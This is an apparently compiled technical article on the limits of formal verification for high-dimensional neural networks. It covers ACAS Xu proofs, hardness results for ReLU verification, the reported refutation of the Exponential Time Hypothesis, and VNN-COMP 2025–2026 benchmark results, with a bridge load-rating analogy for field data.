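# Limits of formal verification for high-dimensional learned systems and the role of field data

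## What verification, dimension and field data mean

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to prove a C compiler and several operating-system kernels correct. Researchers have since applied it to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote. Neural networks are the main example. The method works for networks with a handful of numerical inputs. For networks that take in images or text, researchers have proved only narrow properties, and only for inputs very close to chosen examples. The rest of the evidence about such systems comes from tests and from field data, which are records from a system or its environment during real operation rather than in a laboratory or simulation.

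### The verification problem

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be proved. The verifier returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. A counterexample is a concrete case in which the property fails.

For a neural network all three fit on one line. The system model is a function f, with its parameters frozen. The environment model is a set X of inputs that the network might receive, and the property is a set Y of acceptable outputs. The problem is to decide whether

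for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

The specification is the precise statement of X and Y together. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as a condition on the input paired with a condition on the output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that, in practice, the tools search for an x in X whose output falls outside Y. If they show that there is none, they have proved the property.

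*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal verification to ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 small neural networks. Each network takes in five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One specification covered a range of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead and required that the network never advise "clear of conflict". The verifier proved this for all 42 networks it checked. Another specification limited what one network may advise after a weak left turn when the vertical separation is large. The verifier found a counterexample, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The verifier ran out of time on a third specification.

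Writing down the property to be verified can be the hard part. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) remarks that it is extremely difficult to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Seshia and colleagues see the same difficulty in software that distinguishes humans from other objects on the road. Researchers therefore verify properties they can write down, such as that a small change to an image does not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender.

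A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true, and complete if it can settle every case given enough time. Fast verifiers are usually incomplete. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that ranges from 0 to 2. The analysis passes the whole square of inputs through the network at once, replaces a bent part of the function with a slightly larger straight-sided shape, and gets a range of 0 to 3. The result is sound because no output lies outside that range, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 2.2, even though it does. An incomplete verifier would return "unknown" here, while a complete one would split the square into smaller parts and try again on each.

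### Tests, proofs and ReLU networks

A test checks the system's output on one input, while a proof covers all of X, including inputs that nobody has ever run. Earlier work on certifying the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to show that the networks contain no faulty behaviour. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a run of one of these networks on a grid of 2,662,704 input combinations. That grid has only about 19 values for each of the five inputs, and the run did not check any values in between.

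The difference is easiest to see on a network small enough to work out by hand. Many of the networks that researchers verify are ReLU networks. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise; in symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). So a unit is either off or on, and while it is on it is a linear function. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is linear too. The complete function is therefore a surface made of flat pieces, with creases where units switch.

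Bollig gives a network with three such units that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger. A second network of the same shape has untidy weights, more like those training produces. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), and 92.79 for (4, 93), all close to the maximum. But no number of tests on positive inputs would reveal its error at (−10, −10), where all three units output zero and the network returns only the constant 0.07 instead of −10.

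A proof about the same network takes a few lines. Let X be all pairs with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 10, which form a triangle. Everywhere in it the first two units act linearly and the third contributes nothing, so the network is a single flat piece:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂.

The true maximum on this triangle is x₂, so the error f − x₂ is linear as well, and a linear function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. The errors at the three corners are 0.07, 0.042 and −0.006. The output is therefore within 0.07 of the true maximum for all of the infinitely many pairs in the triangle. The proof does not cover (−10, −10), which lies outside X.

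Verifiers for larger networks can use the same idea. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) goes through the collision-avoidance networks one flat piece at a time and solves linear problems on each. But a network with many inputs and units can have an enormous number of pieces.

### Input and output dimension

The input dimension of a system is the number of independent quantities it takes in, and the output dimension is the number it gives out. Each collision-avoidance network has an input dimension of 5 and an output dimension of 5. The full problem has seven input quantities, but the designers restricted two of them, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost, to a list of set values. They used a separate network for each combination of these values, which makes 45 networks.

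An image classifier has one input for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) includes a classifier for handwritten digits with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, one for each digit. A classifier for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The set of all possible images is easy to describe, because each input lies between a minimum and a maximum brightness. Almost all of these images are visual noise, though, and nobody knows how to define the subset that contains only, say, photographs of roads.

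A language model takes in a long text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces another long text one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has about 4,700 digits. Which outputs are acceptable depends on the prompt, so the set of acceptable outputs, Y, is no easier to write down than the set of inputs, X. Researchers pose a much narrower problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states it for a small continuous set around one input and a description of unsafe outputs. Such a set suits the numbers that represent words inside the model better than the words themselves, because a word can't be shifted slightly.

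A network's size, as well as its input dimension, affects how hard it is to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as still a challenge for verifiers.

### Local and global properties

A local property concerns the surroundings of one chosen input. The most common is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of the chosen one. Katz and colleagues checked this at five arbitrary points of one collision-avoidance network, measuring distance by the largest change in any single input variable. At one point, they proved that the network's advisory stays the same for changes of up to 0.025, and found an input within 0.05 at which it differs. At another, the advisory held for changes of up to 0.1. A proof at one point is therefore a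 poor guide to robustness at another, and even a thousand local proofs do not cover inputs outside the small neighbourhoods they check.

A global property covers the whole input space. For global robustness, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines that space as a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input. Global robustness requires any two inputs that are close together to give similar outputs, so checking it involves comparing two runs of the network. Katz and colleagues do this by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of units, and they managed it only for small networks.

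Any classifier that uses more than one label has a border between labels, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close, so no such classifier can give all nearby inputs the same label. Athavale and colleagues therefore require equal labels only when the network is confident about both inputs. They report that tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for this confidence-based global robustness handled at most tens. Their own tool handles networks of 500 ReLU units and inputs of up to 561 dimensions. This is a large step, but a modest colour photograph has 150,528 dimensions.

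### Field data and safety margins: the example of a bridge

Engineers worked with field data long before neural networks existed, for example on road bridges. *Bridge Load Rating and Posting* (2018), a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes a county bridge on which a typical semi-trailer may legally weigh 36 tons. The bridge has two ratings for such a truck. The inventory rating, 38 tons, is the load that can use the bridge safely for an indefinite period, according to *Definition of Load Ratings* from the Texas transport department (TxDOT). The operating rating, 64 tons, is the most that the owner may permit. Unlimited traffic at that level may shorten the bridge's life, according to the federal rules in eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions*.

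A safety margin is the distance between the limit allowed in operation and the point at which engineers expect failure. For the bridge, the limit is 36 tons and engineers expect failure somewhere above 64, so the margin is more than 28 tons. A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions its makers intend it for. For a driverless car, it covers roads, weather and speeds. For the bridge, it covers vehicles up to the legal weight crossing a structure still in the condition the engineers assumed.

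The guide then gives a simplified teaching case. An inspector finds that one member of a truss bridge has lost 15 percent of its cross-section to corrosion. The county manager mentions that farmers cross the bridge at harvest time with tractors and loaded grain carts, often weighing more than 40 tons. An engineer puts both facts into the model and gets a rating factor of 0.85 for these vehicles, so the bridge can safely carry only 85 percent of their load. The county posts a weight limit and directs the farmers to another route.

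If the original designers had neither listed nor tested for this combination of corrosion and grain carts, it was an unanticipated state. The engineer's calculation could handle it, but only with facts that came from looking at the bridge and knowing who drives over it.

Field data can also be counts, which need to be read alongside their exposure, the amount of operation they cover. Exposure is measured in miles, hours, queries or, for a bridge, trucks. *Protocols for Collecting and Using Traffic Data in Bridge Design* (Sivakumar, Ghosn and Moses, 2008) describes how US engineers set the standard traffic load for new bridges. They used a sample of about 10,000 trucks, weighed at a single site in Ontario over two weeks in 1975, to project the heaviest load to expect in 75 years, a period almost 2,000 times as long as the one sampled. The sample could not reflect other sites, other seasons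 or later growth in traffic, and drivers of overloaded trucks may have avoided the scales.

Leahy, OBrien and colleagues, in *A Review of the HL-93 Bridge Traffic Load Model*, checked the standard against 74 million truck records from 17 sites. On single-lane bridges, the strain expected over 75 years was on average 6.2 percent above the standard. At a typical site it ranged from 22 percent below to 34 percent above, depending on the bridge and the type of strain. Designers multiply the standard load by 1.75, and all the single-lane estimates stayed within that margin, so it covered an error that nobody could have seen in the 1975 data. The new estimates are also projections, because the researchers fitted a curve to the highest daily loads from a few years and extended it to 75 years.

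A sound bridge span that carries a 60-ton truck will also carry a 40-ton truck of the same layout, so a single crossing provides field data about every lighter load. Neural network inputs have no such ordering. Bollig's second network is nearly right at (4, 9) and badly wrong at (−10, −10), even though it has only two inputs rather than 150,528. What can and can't field data show about a system that nobody can check for every input?

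## Mathematical results on the cost of exhaustive checking

The most direct way to check that a system behaves correctly on every input is to test them all. This is possible if the system has few input variables and each is rounded to a modest number of values. With 5 variables and 100 values for each, there are 10^10 combinations, which a computer running a million checks a second can finish in under three hours. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

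| Input | Input dimension | Values for each | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller | 5 | 100 | 10^10 |
| Handwritten digit in black-or-white pixels | 784 | 2 | about 10^236 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 256 | about 10^362,507 |
| Text of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10^5,000 |

At the same speed, the black-or-white digits would take more than 10^222 years.

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make verification slow, because a proof does not have to check them one at a time. For example, a linear function of 150,528 inputs between 0 and 1 multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its value is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The sum of the positive weights is therefore an upper limit for every possible image, and a computer can calculate it in well under a second.

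Insertion sort is another example. It takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. If the first k items are in order before a step, the first k + 1 are in order after it. This short argument proves that the program correctly sorts lists of any length, which covers infinitely many inputs. How much work a proof takes depends on the structure of the function, and a neural network has less structure that a proof can use than a linear function or a sorting program does.

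### The flat regions of a ReLU network

Each flat piece of a ReLU network covers a region of the input space. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the 2^3 = 8 on-off patterns of three units. Bollig's three-unit network for computing the larger of two numbers has only four regions, because two of its units switch along the same line. With n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most on the order of n^d.

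Further layers multiply this number. The first layer is linear within each region, so the second layer's units also switch along flat boundaries there and can cut the region into about n^d pieces. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026), a network with l layers, including the output layer, has at most on the order of n^((l−1)d) regions, where n is the number of units in its widest hidden layer.

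They also give an algorithm that settles the verification problem by listing the regions. It starts with the whole input space as a single region. At each layer, it cuts every region along the switching boundaries of that layer's units, discards pieces with no interior, and records the linear function that applies on each remaining piece. For each final region, it then finds the worst output among the inputs in both the region and X by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. If the worst output is acceptable in every region, the algorithm has proved the property. Otherwise, it has found a counterexample. The method is sound and complete, and its running time is roughly the number of regions multiplied by the time needed to solve a few linear programs.

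Exhaustive checking is difficult because a network can have so many regions. One collision-avoidance network has 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. For a network of that size, the upper limit on the number of regions is about 50^30, or 10^51. Counting the on-off patterns of its 300 units gives a separate upper limit of 2^300, or about 10^90.

With 784 inputs and the same hidden layers, the limit based on input dimension rises to about 10^7,992, while the limit based on units stays at 10^90. So for high-dimensional inputs, the number of units matters more than the number of possible images. A network with 300 units has at most 2^300 regions, whether it has 784 inputs or 150,528. This is far fewer than the 10^362,507 possible images at the larger size, but still far too many to list.

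### NP-completeness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer comes with a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Does this network have a counterexample in X?" is in NP because the counterexample is the certificate, and running the network once is enough to check it.

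The opposite question, whether the property holds for all of X, is in the complementary class coNP. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, then some true properties of networks have no short proof. Field data can likewise disprove the property with one recorded failure, if that failure can be replayed, but no number of recorded successes can prove it.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Froese and colleagues credit both Katz and colleagues and Sälzer and Lange with establishing the problem's hardness.

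Such a proof usually starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and at least one of them must hold. The puzzle is to determine whether the variables can be set so that every clause is satisfied.

A network with one hidden layer can encode any such puzzle. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each variable x, two units compute

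ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x),

which reaches its largest value, ½, only if x is exactly 0 or 1. For the clause above, one more unit computes ReLU(c − a − b). This is 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which violates the clause, and 0 for every other true-or-false assignment. Other clauses get similar units. The network's output is the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms.

The network's output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the assignment satisfies every clause. So a verifier that either proves the output stays below n/2 or finds a counterexample has also determined whether any assignment satisfies every clause. If P and NP are different, which nobody has proved, no algorithm can verify all ReLU networks in polynomial time.

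### Networks with few inputs

The network in this construction has as many inputs as the puzzle has variables, so the hardness might come only from the number of inputs. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, listing the regions takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. For one hidden layer with n = 1,000 units and d = 10 inputs, n^d is 10^30.

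A much better algorithm is conceivable, with a running time of F(d) · N^c, where N is the size of the problem, F may grow arbitrarily fast with the number of inputs d, and the power c does not depend on d. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. For example, if the time were 2^d · n^3, the same network would need about 10^12 steps, or 12 days at a million steps a second, instead of about 10^16 years.

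Algorithms of this kind exist for related questions. An earlier paper by Froese and other co-authors gives one that determines whether a network with one hidden layer ever produces the same output for two different inputs. It takes (d + 1)^d steps multiplied by a fixed power of n. Whether verification also has such an algorithm was an open problem until Froese and colleagues answered it. They proved that the simplest verification question, whether a network's single output is ever positive, is "W[1]-hard" in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer.

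W[1] is a class of problems that researchers believe have no FPT algorithm. A typical one is choosing a committee with one member from each of k departments so that every two members have worked together before. If each department has n people, trying every combination takes about n^k steps, and no known method keeps k out of the exponent of n.

Froese and colleagues translate this problem into a network with k inputs, one for each department. They give every person a number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property. For example, a sum of 10 can only come from 2 and 8. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies two people, and the network can give a higher output for pairs who have worked together.

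With three departments, the highest output is 6 if a suitable committee exists and at most 5 if none does. After subtracting 5, the output can be positive exactly when a suitable committee exists. Since the number of inputs equals the size of the committee, an FPT algorithm for verification would also give an FPT algorithm for deciding whether a committee exists, and for every other problem in W[1]. No such algorithm exists if FPT ≠ W[1], an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

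The problem gets harder with more layers. Researchers believe the classes W[1], W[2] and so on get steadily harder, and the problem for a network with l layers is hard for W[l − 1]. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. Approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is just as hard as finding it exactly.

Researchers often assume that photographs lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible images, and field data might help to describe that surface. But even if that surface had only 20 dimensions, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units could have on the order of 10^60 regions along it. According to Froese and colleagues' theorem, low dimension alone does not give an algorithm whose exponent stays fixed as the dimension rises.

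Some networks with special structure are exceptions, such as the input-convex network, whose weights are restricted so that its output can only curve upwards. Froese and colleagues show that for these networks a computer can find one standard measure of sensitivity to input changes in polynomial time.

### Networks that run in a loop

A controller runs in a loop in which the network issues a command, the system responds, and the new state becomes the next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a very small version of this. Their networks have at most four units in each hidden layer. Each takes in four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers, which become its next input. The verification question is whether a loop that starts anywhere in one box of inputs can ever reach another box, which might represent unsafe states.

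Verifying a single pass through such a network is NP-complete. Verifying a loop with a limited number of steps is also NP-complete if the size of the problem grows in proportion to that number. If the limit is instead written as an ordinary number, each extra digit allows ten times as many steps, and the problem becomes complete for a much larger class, NEXP. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer the question for every network.

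The proof shows that the loop can imitate any computer program. Bournez and colleagues store the program's memory, a string of zeros and ones, as a single number in base 4, writing 1 for each zero and 3 for each one. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Numbers whose first digit is 1 are at most 1/2 and those whose first digit is 3 are at least 3/4, so a few ReLU units can read the first digit even though their output can't jump from one value to another.

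Most points in the input box do not encode any memory, and a false alarm from one of them would invalidate the argument. The fourth number in the loop is a flag that rises above zero when the loop reads an invalid digit and stays above zero from then on. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, so the same limit applies to these loops.

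The theorem's result for unlimited steps assumes exact numbers, however many digits they need. A real controller that stores four 32-bit numbers has at most 2^128 states, so its loop must eventually repeat. The question therefore has a computable answer in principle, though there may be about 3 × 10^38 states to check. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification grows with depth or the number of steps rather than with width. To make verification tractable, designers would have to restrict the weights or how the system changes from one step to the next.

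### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also claimed, more precisely, that listing the regions is essentially the best method. They claimed that for networks of fixed depth, no algorithm could reduce the exponent to a vanishing fraction of the number of inputs. This claim depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n variables, for some fixed c above zero.

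ETH is false. On October 26, 2026, less than eight weeks after Froese and colleagues revised their paper, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm for 3-SAT that beats the limit ETH sets, and Anthropic independently released another. The proof assistant Lean has verified a version of OpenAI's proof. That version has a slightly weaker time bound but still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Root.cz adds that the algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

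ETH therefore no longer supports the claim that enumeration is essentially optimal. The claim may still be true, since the refutation does not supply a faster way to verify networks. The NP-completeness and W-hardness results never depended on ETH. The W-hardness results are reductions between problems and hold unconditionally, but their implications for running times depend on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH would have implied this assumption, but the assumption can be true without ETH.

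Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares the role of FPT ≠ W[1] in parameterized complexity theory to that of P ≠ NP and examines which of the earlier limits it can replace. For network verification, this assumption gives weaker limits than ETH. It rules out a running time whose exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, but an exponent that grows slowly with that number is still possible. For a network with d = 100 inputs and one hidden layer of n = 1,000 units, n^d is 10^300. An algorithm that runs in n^√d steps, which FPT ≠ W[1] does not exclude, would take 10^30.

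Other hypotheses could restore the old limits. Molter describes one by Stefan Szeider about a version of the committee problem with k departments of k people each, for which the new 3-SAT algorithms give no known general speed-up. Szeider hypothesizes that no algorithm for this version has an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k. If he is right, the old limit holds again for cliques, which are groups of k people who have all worked together. It also holds again for network verification, because Froese and colleagues' translation keeps the number of inputs equal to k.

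*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is weaker than ETH. The hypothesis rules out 3-SAT algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, so they do not contradict the hypothesis. The paper also proves that, if the hypothesis holds, the same limit applies to any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated without much growth in size.

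The one-layer network described earlier meets this condition because it has two units for each variable and one for each clause. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can verify all ReLU networks with u units in 2^(u^0.99) steps. Counting on-off patterns gives an upper bound of 2^u, which is not far above that.

The new algorithms have no practical use yet. If the constant hidden in their running time were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.97 million, only slightly below the 1 million for trying every assignment. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no algorithm of this family gains anything on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH, told AFP that the refutation is "still a theoretical result"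 but opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

A speed-up for 3-SAT also does not automatically carry over to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural translation of such a problem into 3-SAT turns n vertices into about n log n variables, which cancels the gain. Translating a neural network into true-or-false variables would also add variables, because its weights and sums would have to be written in binary. None of these papers on the refutation gives a faster algorithm for network verification.

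### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that, under the stated assumptions, any algorithm will be slow on some networks. The networks in the proofs are artificial, with weights that encode a logic puzzle, a committee problem or a computer program. Training on photographs or flight data produces different weights, and no theorem shows whether the resulting networks are hard or easy to check.

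The number of regions is also only an upper limit. A network may have far fewer regions than the formula allows, and regions outside X do not need checking. In the earlier example, Bollig's second network was a single flat piece over the whole input triangle, so checking the three corners was enough. In a small box around one image, many units stay on or stay off throughout, and a verifier can treat them as linear. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) points out that Reluplex, the verifier Katz and colleagues used for the collision-avoidance networks, can often finish without splitting a unit into its on and off cases. Newer verifiers discard large groups of regions at once.

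Enumeration is sometimes practical. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses it to prove that a control system is stable. The method uses a ReLU network to compute an energy-like function, which must always decrease as the system moves. *Hyperlyve* proves that checking this decrease is coNP-complete, but still checks it exactly, region by region, with many regions in parallel.

Hardness results also describe how running time grows with network size, but they don't give the running time for any particular network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that a verifier proved many of the properties in one benchmark in about 13 to 15 seconds each.

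## Benchmark experiments with neural network verifiers

Verifiers that settle a property in seconds calculate bounds on the output that hold for many of a network's flat regions at once, rather than listing the regions, and look more closely only where those bounds are too loose. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to be converging on one way of doing this, a combination of bound propagation and branch and bound.

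### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer, as in the small example from Athavale and colleagues. Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 3. The simplest version of the method uses intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 2. The units cannot both output 2 at once, because the first does so only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it treats the units as independent.

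Branch and bound then splits the problem into two cases. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first unit still outputs at most 2, but the second outputs at most 1, so y is at most 3. By symmetry, y is also at most 3 when x₂ is between −1 and 0, so one split is enough to prove the property.

Proving a tighter limit on y requires splitting the range of x₂ into more slices. On a slice where x₂ varies by w, the interval bound is 2 + w, so proving that y is at most 2.1 takes 20 slices. No finite number of slices proves the exact maximum of 2.

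Splitting one input was enough here. Splitting each of d inputs once gives 2^d boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network and about 10^45,313 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split units into on and off cases instead.

Most leading tools also replace the intervals with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both units gives

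y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, so y is at most 3 without any split. Splitting on the units then gives the exact maximum in three cases:

- If the first unit is off, y equals the second unit's output, which is at most 2.
- If both units are on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

A verifier drops a case as soon as the bounds prove the property there, so it may need to check far fewer than the 2^n cases possible with n units. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds and processes thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

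### The annual verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits total at most six hours. In 2025, this left 116 seconds per instance for the collision-avoidance networks. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost.

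A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels out 15 correct answers. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so if two tools give different answers, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it.

The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive scores in proportion to their points. The main track in 2025 had 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues rank seven tools: α,β-CROWN (1,566.9), NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of about 2,700 instances, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. One benchmark with only 30 inputs supplied 1,080 of the instances.

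The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, was larger. It reused all 25 benchmarks from the two tracks of 2025, some in revised form, and added five, for a total of 3,618 instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first again, Vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

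A deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, came ninth. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. Its developer intended it partly to find benchmarks that are now too easy to distinguish between modern verifiers.

### Results by input dimension

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on 13 of the 2025 benchmarks, in rough order of input dimension. "Unsettled" means the tool produced neither a proof nor a valid counterexample within the time limit.

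| Benchmark | Input dimension | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Taxiing aircraft (linearizenn) | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts (collins-rul-cnn) | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small images, short time limits (cora) | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
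| Small photographs (cifar100) | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks (ViT) | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Indoor camera movement (metaroom) | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Larger photographs (tinyimagenet) | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The tool settled every instance with six inputs or fewer. Three tools settled all 186 collision-avoidance instances within the time limit. Verifying these instances originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

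Small network size is only part of the explanation, because a very large network can also be checked if it has few inputs. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters and two inputs, and five of the seven tools settled every instance in that benchmark. Most of the weights in these networks are zero, which may help.

The image results need more care because the benchmarks' proposers selected the instances. For cifar100 and tinyimagenet, they removed pictures for which simple linear bounds already gave a proof. For the transformer networks, they also removed pictures for which a standard search found a counterexample, which explains the zero in that row. α,β-CROWN therefore settled 62.5 percent of a deliberately difficult set of transformer cases, and would probably settle a higher share of ordinary pictures. However, the proposers had made these networks unusually small to help the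 verifiers. The networks have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of pictures correctly.

Verifiers settled all 18 VGGNet16 instances at 150,528 inputs, which appears to contradict the trend. But some of these instances allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow the whole image to change. If only one pixel can change, the problem has at most three free inputs, whatever the size of the image. The time limits were also longer, averaging 20 minutes per instance in 2026, compared with 100 seconds for cifar100.

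Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that standard search methods often find counterexamples for non-robust networks quickly, but that proving robustness is harder. At 1.2 million inputs, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each found six counterexamples and no proofs. In the cora benchmark, 131 of the 153 settled instances were counterexamples, so a high share of settled instances can mean that most of the properties were false.

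NNV scored higher on cifar100, declaring 190 of the 200 properties proved. However, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must be wrong. The organisers penalised exactly 19 in a second count, which allowed for small rounding differences between machines. NNV includes conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

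### Whole operating ranges and single pictures

Low- and high-dimensional problems differ most in what the proofs cover. The cersyve benchmark checks safety certificates for controllers. A certificate is a network that marks some states of the system as safe. Every state it marks must respect the system's constraints, and a system that starts in a marked state must remain in one. The verifier checks both conditions for every state within fixed bounds, not just near chosen examples. For six of the 12 instances, α,β-CROWN proved that both conditions hold throughout this space, which has at most six dimensions.

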